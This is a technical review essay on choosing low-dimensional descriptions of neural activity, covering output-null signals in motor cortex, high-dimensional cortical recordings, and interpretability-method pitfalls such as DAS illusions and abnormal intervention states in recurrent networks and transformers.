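Whether a direction is output-null depends only on the readout, so activity along it can have large or small variance. In the table, preparation moves the state by 7.1 spikes per second along the null direction, while movement moves it by 4.2 along the potent one. If the null activity had five times the standard deviation of the potent activity, it would account for 25/26, or 96%, of their combined variance. With 1,000 neurons and six independent patterns of muscle activity, at least 994 orthogonal directions are output-null, and these can include both the largest and the smallest principal components.

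### Muscle commands and trajectory tangling

Recordings suggest that much of the largest activity in motor cortex is output-null. In *Motor Cortex Embeds Muscle-like Commands in an Untangled Population Response*, Russo et al. (2018) found that signals unlike muscle activity dominated motor cortex as monkeys cycled a pedal by hand. The muscle-like commands were part of a larger pattern, which they could predict from muscle activity by assuming that the cortex keeps "trajectory tangling" low.

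Tangling is high when two similar states are followed by very different changes. Its measure at time $t$ is

$$Q(t) = \max_{t'} \frac{\|\dot h_t - \dot h_{t'}\|^2}{\|h_t - h_{t'}\|^2 + \varepsilon}$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of the state and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In a tangled network, a little noise can move the state onto a path that leads somewhere else.

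For example, suppose a muscle has to follow $\sin t$. If the network's only activity is $\sin t$, that activity passes through zero twice per cycle, once rising and once falling. The state is the same both times, so it can't determine what comes next, and $Q$ reaches $4/\varepsilon$. Adding $\cos t$ along an output-null direction turns the path into a circle. The distance between any two states on this circle equals the distance between their rates of change, which keeps $Q$ just below 1. The output-null activity accounts for half of the variance, and the network needs it to keep the rhythm going.

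Tangling was much lower in motor cortex than in the muscles, in monkeys cycling or reaching and in rodents walking or grasping. Visual and somatosensory cortex did not show this effect.

The abstract argument fits what happens in networks trained on real muscle activity. In *Motor cortex activity across movement speeds is predicted by network-level strategies* (2022), Saxena, Russo and colleagues trained 100 recurrent networks to reproduce the activity of monkeys' arm muscles at eight cycling speeds, and 96 succeeded. Three PCs explained over 80% of the variance in both the networks and the muscles, but the leading patterns differed. The networks' activity followed an ellipse in the top two dimensions whatever the shape of the muscle output, and a third dimension separated the speeds.

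The networks' leading components also predicted the activity of recorded neurons better than the muscles' leading components did, and the difference was significant for 90 of the 96 networks. The advantage in $R^2$ ranged from 0.03 to 0.55, depending on the monkey, cycling direction and network.

Saxena and colleagues then pushed a network's state in two directions. A push along a muscle readout, at right angles to the top two PCs, changed the output but barely affected the later course of the ellipse. A push in the plane of the ellipse, at right angles to the readouts, permanently shifted the timing. The oblique networks described earlier responded similarly. These pushes are causal evidence about the networks, but the case that the same holds in monkeys rests on the resemblance between their neural activity and that of the networks.

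Another cycling experiment shows that the leading components can reveal little about the output. *Motor cortex signals for each arm are mixed across hemispheres and neurons* (2019) compared the hemisphere that drives the moving arm with the one that does not. Five PCs explained about 80% of the variance during steady cycling, and the dominant signals were nearly identical in the two hemispheres. The paper notes that smaller signals could still differ considerably, and that a harder task with varied speeds or loads might reveal them.

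*An emerging view of neural geometry in motor cortex supports high-performance decoding* (2025) shows that the neural paths for forward and backward cycling are well separated in the third dimension wherever they appear to cross in a plot of the top two dimensions. The two-dimensional plot alone would therefore wrongly suggest high tangling.

Large output-null signals also appear in movements other than cycling. In *Cortical sculpting of a rhythmic motor program* (2025), the largest factor in the motor cortex activity of animals stepping over obstacles reflected preparation for the approaching obstacle. This factor was equally strong whichever forelimb led, and it was much larger than the commands sent to the muscles.

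Activity outside the directions that best separate experimental conditions can also matter. *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification* (2025) fitted models to recordings from mice that heard a tone, waited 1.2 seconds and then licked left or right. Three directions best distinguished the tone, the choice and the response, but in the models, activity outside them drove the decision. The other directions need not have low variance, because the three were chosen by how well they separate conditions rather than by variance.

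### Behavioural information in the smaller components

In the cycling studies, the commands are small compared with the leading components. A stronger claim is that components researchers usually discard as noise carry information about behaviour. Sometimes discarding them makes no measurable difference. In one set of motor cortex recordings, decoders predicted muscle activity as well from a low-dimensional summary as from all the recorded neurons, during both constrained and unconstrained behaviour.

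Li, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing unexpected complex encoding but simple decoding mechanisms in motor cortex*, reached a different conclusion about hand velocity. They used recordings from three monkeys, one steering around an obstacle, one reaching outwards from a centre and one reaching at its own pace. They extracted the activity related to movement with a neural network, then divided the extracted signals into larger and smaller PCs.

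The smaller components contained a good deal of information about velocity, but in a nonlinear form that a linear decoder could not recover from them alone. Adding them to the larger components still improved linear decoding, especially of fine differences in speed. With all the components, a linear decoder did about as well as a nonlinear one.

This combined benefit may depend on how activity unfolds over time. The linear decoder was a Kalman filter, which also uses earlier activity, and two PCs can be correlated across a time lag even if they are uncorrelated at any one moment. An ordinary linear regression on activity at the same moment would not show this benefit, because the contributions of uncorrelated PCs to $R^2$ add up, so a PC that contributes nothing by itself would contribute nothing in combination.

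*eLife*, which published the study, rated its significance "useful" and its evidence "incomplete". The extraction network is trained partly to make velocity easy to decode, so it might give small components information that the original activity did not contain. Li and colleagues argue that any added signal would appear with the opposite sign in the activity the extraction leaves behind, and they found little information about movement there. They also tested the method on artificial data with a known answer. However, the leftover activity contains most of the noise, and they themselves argue that noise can hide small signals, so this check could miss a small added signal. Even if the information is real, decoding it shows only that it is available, not that the muscles or any other neurons use it.

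### A force-tracking task with one degree of freedom

If low-dimensional activity reflects simple movements, a task with a single output should produce activity with very few dimensions. *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills* (Amematsro, Trautmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two monkeys that pushed forward on a fixed handle. The force set the height of a Pac-Man icon, which had to meet a scrolling path of dots. One monkey learned 12 force profiles and the other 11, including steady levels, ramps and sine waves of up to 3 cycles per second.

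The researchers collected the cortical data with Neuropixels probes, which record from hundreds of sites at once, and pooled it over several sessions. In one monkey, they also recorded individual motor units, each a group of muscle fibres controlled by a single neuron in the spinal cord.

| | Motor cortex, monkey C | Motor cortex, monkey I | Motor units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number recorded | 1,257 neurons | 864 neurons | 134 units |
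| PCs that hold 90% of variance | More than 75 | More than 75 | 4 |
| Share of variance along the force readout | At most 13% | At most 7% | Up to 73% |

Noise probably does not explain the high cortical count. Amematsro and colleagues averaged over many trials, and the range of a neuron's firing rate was typically 32 times its standard error. For a rate that varies like a sine wave, an error of that size would add less than 1% to the variance.

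A linear readout recovered the force almost perfectly from cortical activity, with an $R^2$ of 0.99 in one monkey and 0.96 in the other. The readout's share of the variance depends on how strongly the regression penalises large weights, so the table gives the highest share across a range of penalties. Even at the higher of these shares, 13%, most of the activity was unrelated to the current force. But 13% is about 160 times the average share of 1,257 directions, so the force signal was not tiny.

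The other activity seems to reflect how the monkey produces the force. When the target changed slowly, the monkeys mainly corrected errors as they saw them. With fast targets, they also had to recognise the coming pattern and produce it from memory. Amematsro and colleagues used sparse component analysis, a method that favours factors active only some of the time, and could distinguish about 26 factors in one monkey and 24 in the other. The average factor was active in 3.0 of 12 conditions in the first monkey and 4.9 of 11 in the second.

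These factors are the closest match in the recordings to rarely used directions. Each accounted for only 1.1–6.3% of the captured variance. One group was active only when force rose slowly, and the decoder predicted slowly rising force less accurately without that group. The test changed only the decoder, so it doesn't show whether the monkey could have produced the force without these factors.

A factor with 2% of the variance also differs from a principal component with 2%, because PCA tends to combine factors that are active at different times. A leading PC may therefore contain parts of several rare factors, and dropping the smaller PCs could distort a rare factor without removing it completely. Sparse component analysis captured 94% as much variance as PCA, so separating the factors lost little explained variance.

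In a second experiment, the monkeys also learned an upside-down version in which pushing harder moved the icon down. The researchers flipped the targets too, so both versions required the same forces. Cortical activity followed similarly shaped paths in the two versions, but the paths had different centres and partly different directions. One readout predicted the force in both, with an $R^2$ of 0.96 and 0.97 in the two monkeys, although it held at most 8.7% and 5.0% of the variance. (The dots also had a different colour in the upside-down version. Amematsro and colleagues can't rule out an effect of colour but think it unlikely.)

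When one monkey kept the same strategy but had to push up to 67% harder to move the icon the same distance, its activity changed much less than it did between the two versions of the task. The variance in motor cortex therefore tracked how the monkey controlled the force more closely than it tracked the force itself.

### How the count grows with the number of neurons

A recording of fewer than 75 neurons could not have shown more than 75 dimensions. The number of dimensions counted can also keep rising as researchers record more neurons, even if they find no new shared patterns.

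Suppose each neuron has a variance of 1, half from five equally strong patterns shared by all the neurons and half from independent noise. Then the covariance matrix of $N$ neurons has five eigenvalues of $0.1N + 0.5$, and the rest are 0.5.

| Neurons recorded | PCs needed for 90% of variance | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 11.4 |
| 100 | 80 | 17.4 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 19.7 |

The 90% count is always 80% of the number of neurons, because five patterns can't account for the noise. The participation ratio levels off at 20, still four times the number of shared patterns. This is an extreme example, but it shows why small components in noisy recordings need their own test before anyone treats them as signals.

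In recordings with up to 1,000 electrodes in each of four animals, the number of PCs needed to explain a fixed share of the variance also rose with the number of electrodes and did not level off. More complex movements had comparatively little effect on this number. At 1,000 electrodes, the directions needed to decode reaches accurately held less than 0.1% of the variance. The average share of a single direction among 1,000 is 0.1%, so a fixed signal's percentage can shrink partly because the recording has more dimensions.

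Noise may not account for all of this growth. Imaging of a million neurons in mouse cortex also showed dimensionality growing without limit, although 16 dimensions related to behaviour contained half of the neural variance. The additional dimensions corresponded to fine patterns spread across the cortex, with no immediate link to what the mouse was doing. They may reflect internal processes, but without such a link it is hard to tell what they contribute.

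The rate of growth depends on the measure and on what one wants to find. In *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* (2026), participation ratios in several brain areas also rose with the number of neurons, but less than proportionally. *Scaling Properties of Dimensionality Reduction for Neural Populations and Network Models* (2016) found that tens of neurons in monkey visual cortex were enough to identify the dominant shared patterns. Small recordings can therefore capture the largest components but miss many smaller ones. When *Estimating the dimensionality of the manifold underlying multi-electrode neural recordings* (2021) compared methods on simulated recordings with known dimension, the usual cutoff at a fixed share of the variance was the least accurate.

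The number of PCs needed to capture most of the variance also depends on the behaviour. Five PCs captured about 80% of the variance in steady cycling, but *Motor Cortical Computations Underlying Natural Dexterous Movement in Freely Flying Bats* (2026) reports that the first ten captured only about half on one flight path. Perich (2026), in *Dimensionality*, argues that high and low counts need not conflict, because some measure the embedding dimension and others the intrinsic dimension. In rats exploring a flat floor, for instance, the activity of position-coding grid cells occupied about six linear dimensions (the embedding dimension) but lay close to the surface of a doughnut, which has two dimensions (the intrinsic dimension).

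Even 1,000 neurons are a small sample of motor cortex, and whether a direction is output-null can depend on neurons that weren't recorded. In the two-neuron example, suppose a researcher records only neuron 1. Its rate rises by 5 spikes per second when the animal prepares to reach left and by 3 when it moves. Neuron 2 cancels the first change's effect on the muscle, but the researcher can't tell that from the recording.

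## Choosing dimensions and checking the choice

Someone who simulates a network can test a choice of dimensions, because they can record every unit and change the activity along any direction. The choice can be wrong by leaving out directions that the network needs, or by including directions that can change its output but that it never uses.

### Rules for choosing directions

Mante and colleagues found their motion, colour, choice and context directions by regression. For each unit $i$, one fits

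$$h_i = \beta_{i1} z_1 + \beta_{i2} z_2 + \dots + \text{error}$$

where $z_1, z_2, \dots$ are task variables, such as the strength of the motion or the final choice. The coefficients of one variable across all units form a vector, which gives that variable's direction. A weak signal gets a direction of its own as long as its variable is on the list. Regression can also miss combinations of listed variables. If a unit is active when exactly one of two conditions holds, and all four combinations are equally common, its coefficients for both conditions are zero.

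Demixed principal component analysis uses the same labels but looks for several components per variable. It first splits the average activity into parts. Suppose a unit's average activity is 10 for a left stimulus and 2 for a right one in the first context, and 11 and 3 in the second. The stimulus moves the activity by 4 to either side of its mean and the context moves it by 0.5, so context accounts for 0.25 of a total variance of 16.25, or 1.5%. After splitting every unit's activity in this way, the method fits each part separately. For the context part $X_c$ of the activity $X$, it minimises

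$$\|X_c - F_c D_c X\|^2$$

where $D_c$ reads a few components from the full activity and $F_c$ maps them back to the units. A context signal with 1.5% of the variance then heads the list of context components, instead of coming far down a common list.

Preferential subspace identification (Sani et al., 2021) first finds the dimensions of past neural activity that best predict future behaviour, then adds dimensions to account for the remaining neural activity. It assumes that a low-dimensional hidden state changes linearly over time and drives both the neural activity and the behaviour. Because the model is linear, it can miss a switch that reverses the sign of later inputs. If those inputs are positive as often as negative, the switch does not change the average output, so a linear model cannot use the switch to predict the output.

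Distributed alignment search (DAS) chooses directions by what happens when the researcher changes them. Let $h_A$ and $h_B$ be the hidden states for two inputs, and $d$ a direction. The intervention replaces $h_B$ with

$$h_B' = h_B + d\,d^\top (h_A - h_B)$$

which copies only the activity along $d$ from the first state into the second. If $d$ stores a remembered colour, for example, the network should now answer the second trial with the colour from the first. Gradient descent adjusts $d$, or several directions together, until as many outputs as possible match such predictions, while the network's own weights stay fixed.

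The table compares these four rules with three from earlier sections. Manohar, Kutz and Brunton (2018) explain in *Optimal Sensor and Actuator Selection using Balanced Model Reduction* that when calculating the matrices for balanced truncation exactly takes too much computation, one can estimate them from impulse responses, the reactions to single brief inputs.

| Rule | Ranks directions by | Needs | Main weakness |
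|---|---|---|---|
| Activity variance (PCA) | Share of activity variance | Recorded states | Misses weak or rare signals with large effects |
| Regression on task variables | No ranking, one direction per variable | A label for each variable | Misses unlabelled signals and some combinations |
| Demixed components | Variance within each variable's part | Labels, and trials for every combination | Misses unlabelled signals and differences between single trials |
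| Behaviour-prioritising state-space model | Prediction of later behaviour | Activity and behaviour recorded together | Misses switches with no average effect |
| Balanced truncation | Drive from inputs combined with effect on outputs | A stable linear model or impulse responses | Misses effects that depend on multiplying signals |
| Change in input Jacobian | Change in the response to the next input | Derivatives of the update rule | Misses effects that take several steps |
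| Learned causal subspace (DAS) | Success in changing outputs as predicted | Control over the activity, and a hypothesis | Can select directions the network never uses |

PCA and balanced truncation can miss a rarely used switch that reverses the effect of later inputs. Regression and demixed components would find it only if the researcher already had a label for it. Measuring the change in the input Jacobian requires no label, so it is a good first search when one suspects a switch. But it would not find a small direction that only feeds the readout, so it makes sense to use more than one rule.

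### Simplified models on new inputs

A set of directions that works on familiar inputs may fail on others. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) showed this in transformers, which have no recurrent state. Instead, a transformer's attention layer compares a query vector from the current position with key vectors from earlier ones, and the positions that match best contribute most to the result.

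The models learned a Dyck language, which consists of sequences of balanced brackets, with 20 bracket types nested up to 10 deep. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. Friedman and colleagues trained two-layer models with 32 dimensions on 200,000 sequences, and scored them on closing brackets at least ten positions after their partners. Each test set had 20,000 sequences. One set reused patterns of opening and closing from training with different bracket types, others had new patterns, and another had deeper nesting. The full models were perfect on familiar patterns, almost perfect on new ones, and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

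The researchers then ran a singular value decomposition on the second layer's keys and queries from 1,000 training sequences, and projected all keys and queries onto the leading directions. With four of the 32 dimensions, the simplified models made nearly the same predictions as the originals on familiar patterns. Their predictions often differed on new patterns, although the originals made almost no mistakes there. With eight dimensions, the simplified model still did poorly at depths of 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. Sequence length alone does not explain the gap, because the sequences with familiar patterns had at most 30 symbols and the simplified models also made errors on new patterns of similar length.

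The errors suggest that the smaller components added precision about nesting depth. One of the leading components encodes whether the depth is odd or even, and the simplified models kept this distinction. When they attended to the wrong bracket, it was usually an even number of positions away from the right one.

A different simplification led to the opposite error. Friedman and colleagues replaced the attention pattern with one that puts all the weight on the best match. The simplified model matched the original except on deeper nesting, where it performed slightly better. Someone who studied only the simplified model would therefore overestimate how well the original handles deeper nesting.

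The gap also appeared in four-layer models trained on Java to predict the next character of code. Simplified versions agreed with these models less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for words that appeared earlier in the same function. Reducing one attention head from 64 dimensions to 16 lowered agreement on such words to 75% in Java, and to as little as 61% in the other languages. But deeper nesting in Java produced no clear gap, perhaps because real code contains other clues to which bracket comes next.

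The failures may have occurred because the training data produced no activity along the directions needed for new inputs, or too little for those directions to rank highly. Recomputing the directions with new inputs included would fix the first problem but not necessarily the second. Friedman and colleagues cite Lampinen and colleagues' finding that rare and difficult features can account for little variance.

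They simplified a single attention layer or head at a time, in small models. In a recurrent network, the reduced state feeds into the next update, so an error's effect can depend on its direction. If each step adds an error of 0.01 along a line attractor, the total reaches 0.5 after 50 steps. Along a direction where displacements halve at every step, the total never exceeds 0.02.

In Hawes and Nolan's reward-track network, 15 components were also enough only at the training speeds. The full network still worked at the new speeds, so the reduction to 15 components caused the failure. If a full network also fails on new inputs, comparing accuracy is not enough, and one has to check whether the full and reduced networks make the same mistakes.

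### Directions that work but that the network does not use

Reducing a network can hide what it does, while intervening on it can suggest a mechanism that it doesn't have. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the second problem with a network of three hidden units that copies its input $x$ to its output:

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\,h_2 + 1\cdot h_3$$

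The signal travels through unit 3. Unit 1 also varies with the input, but it is disconnected from the output. Unit 2 is dormant, meaning it could change the output but never varies. We can copy the activity along the direction $d = (1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, which mixes units 1 and 2, from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1.

| Run | Hidden state | Output | Distance from nearest normal state | Output with unit 2 reset to 0 |
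|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Input 5 | (5, 0, 5) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Input 1, unit 3 copied from input 5 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 | 2.8 | 5 |
| Input 1, direction $d$ copied from input 5 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 | 2.4 | 1 |

Both interventions produce the output 5, but the last one does so through unit 2, which the network never uses. Unit 1 supplies the difference between the two inputs, and moving along $d$ transfers that difference to unit 2.

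Multiplying a direction's variance by its squared effect on the output does not help. If the input has variance 1, the variance along $d$ is 0.5 and its squared effect is 2, so $d$ scores 1, the same as unit 3. Balanced truncation avoids this mistake because it accounts for how directions vary together. Here it would return $(1,0,1)$, the only pattern that inputs produce.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same problem in the language model GPT-2. The model had to complete sentences that mention two people and repeat one of the names, and the correct completion was the other name. They used DAS to find one direction that carries the order of the names, first in a feedforward layer and then in the residual stream, the running sum of all the layers' outputs. The feedforward layer has 3,072 activations but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions are disconnected. In the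 table, a 100% reduction means that, on average, the model has no preference left for the correct name.

| What they copied between sentences | Reduction in preference for the correct name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feedforward layer | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
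| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Removing the disconnected part of each direction eliminated most of the feedforward direction's effect but almost none of the residual-stream direction's. Makelov and colleagues concluded that the feedforward direction works mainly by activating a dormant route.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the same test would reject a good direction. Even unit 3 of the small network has a disconnected part, because raising it by 2 while lowering unit 2 by 1 leaves the output unchanged. They remove this part and calculate that copying what remains gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. They get 1.8 because they leave the remaining vector shorter than length one. Rescaling it to length one, as the copying formula requires, gives exactly 5, but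 so does the same treatment of the misleading direction $d$. Because the network has only one output, removing the disconnected parts makes all directions identical, so the test can't separate good directions from bad ones in this network. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial here, since rotating the hidden layer exchanges the roles of the two directions.

Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. The model gets 91.6% of these sentences right, and they interpret an intervention that changes 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. A large reduction in preference can also be trivial, since a fall in the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a 50% reduction. Makelov and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that several parts of a model often share a signal, so a part that consistently removes half the preference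 is important even if it can't change the answer alone.

The −8% is probably the most telling result. Copying the entire layer does not move the model towards the other name at all, so it would be strange if one direction within the layer normally carried the order of the names to the output. The layer could contain two signals that cancel, but Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely. Wu and colleagues prefer to call such directions facts about distributed representations instead of illusions. That is reasonable if the question is which directions can steer a network, but it doesn't show that the network normally uses them.

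### Abnormal states after an intervention

In the small network, copying along $d$ produced a state the network never reaches by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that three common types of intervention, including DAS, often produce such states. This can be harmless if the difference doesn't affect later computations. But in a small circuit they constructed, adding the average difference between two classes changed the circuit's decision for both members of one class. For one of them, the change came entirely from a unit that is inactive for every normal input. An intervention can also look correct in one context and cause a new error in another, so they recommend testing it in several.

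Measuring how far the altered state lies from normal ones may not catch these cases. In the three-unit network, the copy through unit 3 lies further from normal states than the misleading one does. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this use of distance in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. They added hidden routes that stayed inactive on all the test sentences but could become active after an intervention. By switching the routes off, they could tell which successful interventions depended on them.

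They measured detection by the probability that a success through a hidden route scores higher than a genuine one, so 0.5 is chance. On a task that required choosing between "he" and "she", two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, which means that hidden-route successes were usually closer to normal states than genuine ones. A test of later activity worked much better, scoring 0.82 or more when the hidden route pushed individual units outside their normal ranges. This test holds each later unit within the range it shows in normal runs with the same output, similar to resetting unit 2 in the table, and measures how much of the intervention's effect disappears.

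It was much less reliable when every unit stayed within its normal range and only the combination was abnormal, scoring 0.39–0.70 in the three larger models. Comparing combinations with nearby normal states raised most of these scores to 0.73–0.85, but on one task in one model the score was still no better than chance.

DAS was especially prone to using the hidden routes. When Liu and Chen trained it on models in which these routes visibly affected individual units, 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on them. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard interventions relied on units outside their normal ranges. The main exception was a version of DAS that could not use the most obvious directions, where 49 of 154 successes on one task in one model appeared to rely on such units. These figures are reassuring about individual units, but the measurement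 detected at most 2.6% of the planted routes that stayed in range, so it provides little evidence about abnormal combinations of units.

### Maps that can match anything

DAS normally looks for straight directions, but networks may store information along curves. More flexible maps from hidden states to an algorithm's variables could capture those curves. However, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that an unrestricted map can match any network that solves a task to any algorithm that solves it.

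The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that different inputs produce different hidden states, and that every output is reachable from every layer. It also requires the steps of the algorithm to fit the order of the layers. Under these conditions the hidden state identifies the input, so a sufficiently flexible map can use it to assign whatever intermediate values the algorithm requires. The resulting match with the algorithm reflects the map's flexibility and provides no specific information about the network.

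Such maps even worked on networks that could not do the task. An eight-layer reversible neural network, used as the map, matched randomly initialised language models to an algorithm for the repeated-name task with 100% accuracy. Linear maps approached that accuracy only after the language model had learned the task. A flexible map had low accuracy when Sutter and colleagues tested it on names absent from its training data, so testing on new inputs is a useful safeguard here too. Restricting the map to straight directions also helps, although the GPT-2 results show that a straight direction can still be misleading.

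### Checking three components with 95% of the variance

Suppose a network of 100 units keeps a running total over trials of 200 steps. In 2% of trials, a brief cue means that the network should subtract later inputs instead of adding them. The first three PCs of the network's activity explain 60%, 25% and 10% of the variance, and the next four explain 1.5%, 0.6%, 0.4% and 0.3%. A researcher wants to describe the network using only the first three PCs.

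The researcher should start by running the network on those three components, with activity along the other 97 held at its average at every step. Reconstructing recorded states from the three components would only confirm that they explain 95% of the variance, whereas running the reduced network can reveal that a low-variance component drives a high-variance one. If the reduced network fails, two partial versions help locate the cause. In the first, the network runs normally but the readout receives only the three components, so errors mean that the output comes partly from the others. In the second, the readout receives the whole state but the recurrent update receives only the three components, so errors mean that the dynamics depend on the others.

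Next, the researcher should compare the outputs of the full and reduced networks separately for each condition, because overall accuracy can stay high even when the reduced network fails in a rare condition. For example, if the reduced network is right on 99% of ordinary trials but only 10% of cued ones, its overall accuracy is still 97.2%.

A random sample may also contain too few cued trials: 500 trials would include only about ten. If the reduced network failed on a tenth of cued trials, a test with ten of them would show no failures 35% of the time, while a test with 100 would almost certainly show at least one. The researcher should therefore deliberately generate many cued trials, and also try longer trials, stronger inputs, cues at unusual times and two cues in one trial. These tests reveal components that look unnecessary only because the original recording rarely engaged them. If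 the reduced network fails, the researcher can recompute the PCs with the new trials included to see whether the first recording was too narrow or variance is the wrong way to rank components.

The researcher should then delete the small components one at a time, leaving the others free. This can show which component a function depends on, but it can miss a function that two components share. Makelov and colleagues mention a similar problem in language models, where backup components become active when the usual ones are removed. Deleting components in pairs is manageable for a network this small, since 97 components form 4,656 pairs. For larger groups, it is easier to delete all 97 and restore them a few at a time. If restoring either of two groups repairs the cued trials, both groups carry the signal.

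Suppose that deleting component 6, with 0.4% of the variance, ruins the cued trials. To check that this isn't just the result of removing some activity, the researcher needs control directions with the same variance. A mixture of components 5 and 7 has the variance

$$0.6\sin^2\theta + 0.3\cos^2\theta$$

which is 0.4% when $\theta$ is about 35 degrees. Random mixtures of more components provide further controls. If deleting them does little harm, the amount of variance removed cannot explain the effect. For a rarely used direction, the controls should also have similar peaks, because steady activity with the same variance never gets as large.

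Finally, the researcher should check whether the altered network stays within its normal range of states. Checking each component separately is not enough. In an example from Grant and colleagues, normal states fill a disc of radius 1. Replacing one coordinate of a state with that of another state can put the result 1.41 from the centre, although both coordinates are within their usual limits. Researchers can detect such cases by measuring the distance to the nearest normal state, but a small distance does not rule out a dormant route.

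A researcher can repeat the intervention while keeping each unit, at every later step, within its range on normal trials with the same output. If the effect disappears, it depended on abnormal activity. This check detects interventions that appear to succeed but act through dormant routes, as well as damage that comes from a general breakdown. Liu and Chen tested the method on transformers, so its reliability in recurrent networks is unknown.

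Their idea of planting something known is also worth borrowing. The researcher could add a small switch to a copy of the network and check whether the procedure finds it. If it doesn't, a negative result for the original network means little.

### When variance is a sound first choice

Variance is the right criterion for plotting the activity or reconstructing it with the smallest squared error. It is also a sensible starting point when there are no labels and no known output, because most other criteria need one or the other. PCA uses no hypothesis, so a researcher can't unintentionally fit its directions to one, as can happen with DAS.

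In some networks, variance is also a good guide to influence. If a stable linear network has symmetric weights, receives white noise and is read out along the same directions its inputs enter, the two matrices used in balanced truncation are equal. Variance and balanced truncation then rank directions in the same order.

A small readout also makes explained variance a safer way to choose dimensions because, as in the aligned networks, it limits how much the discarded activity can directly change the output. The discarded activity can still affect the output through later steps, so the researcher still has to run the reduced network.

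When the recordings are noisy or short, PCA can also serve as a first filter before another rule, but the variance cutoff should be high. In the example above, a 95% cutoff would remove component 6 before another rule could select it, while a 99% cutoff would probably keep it.
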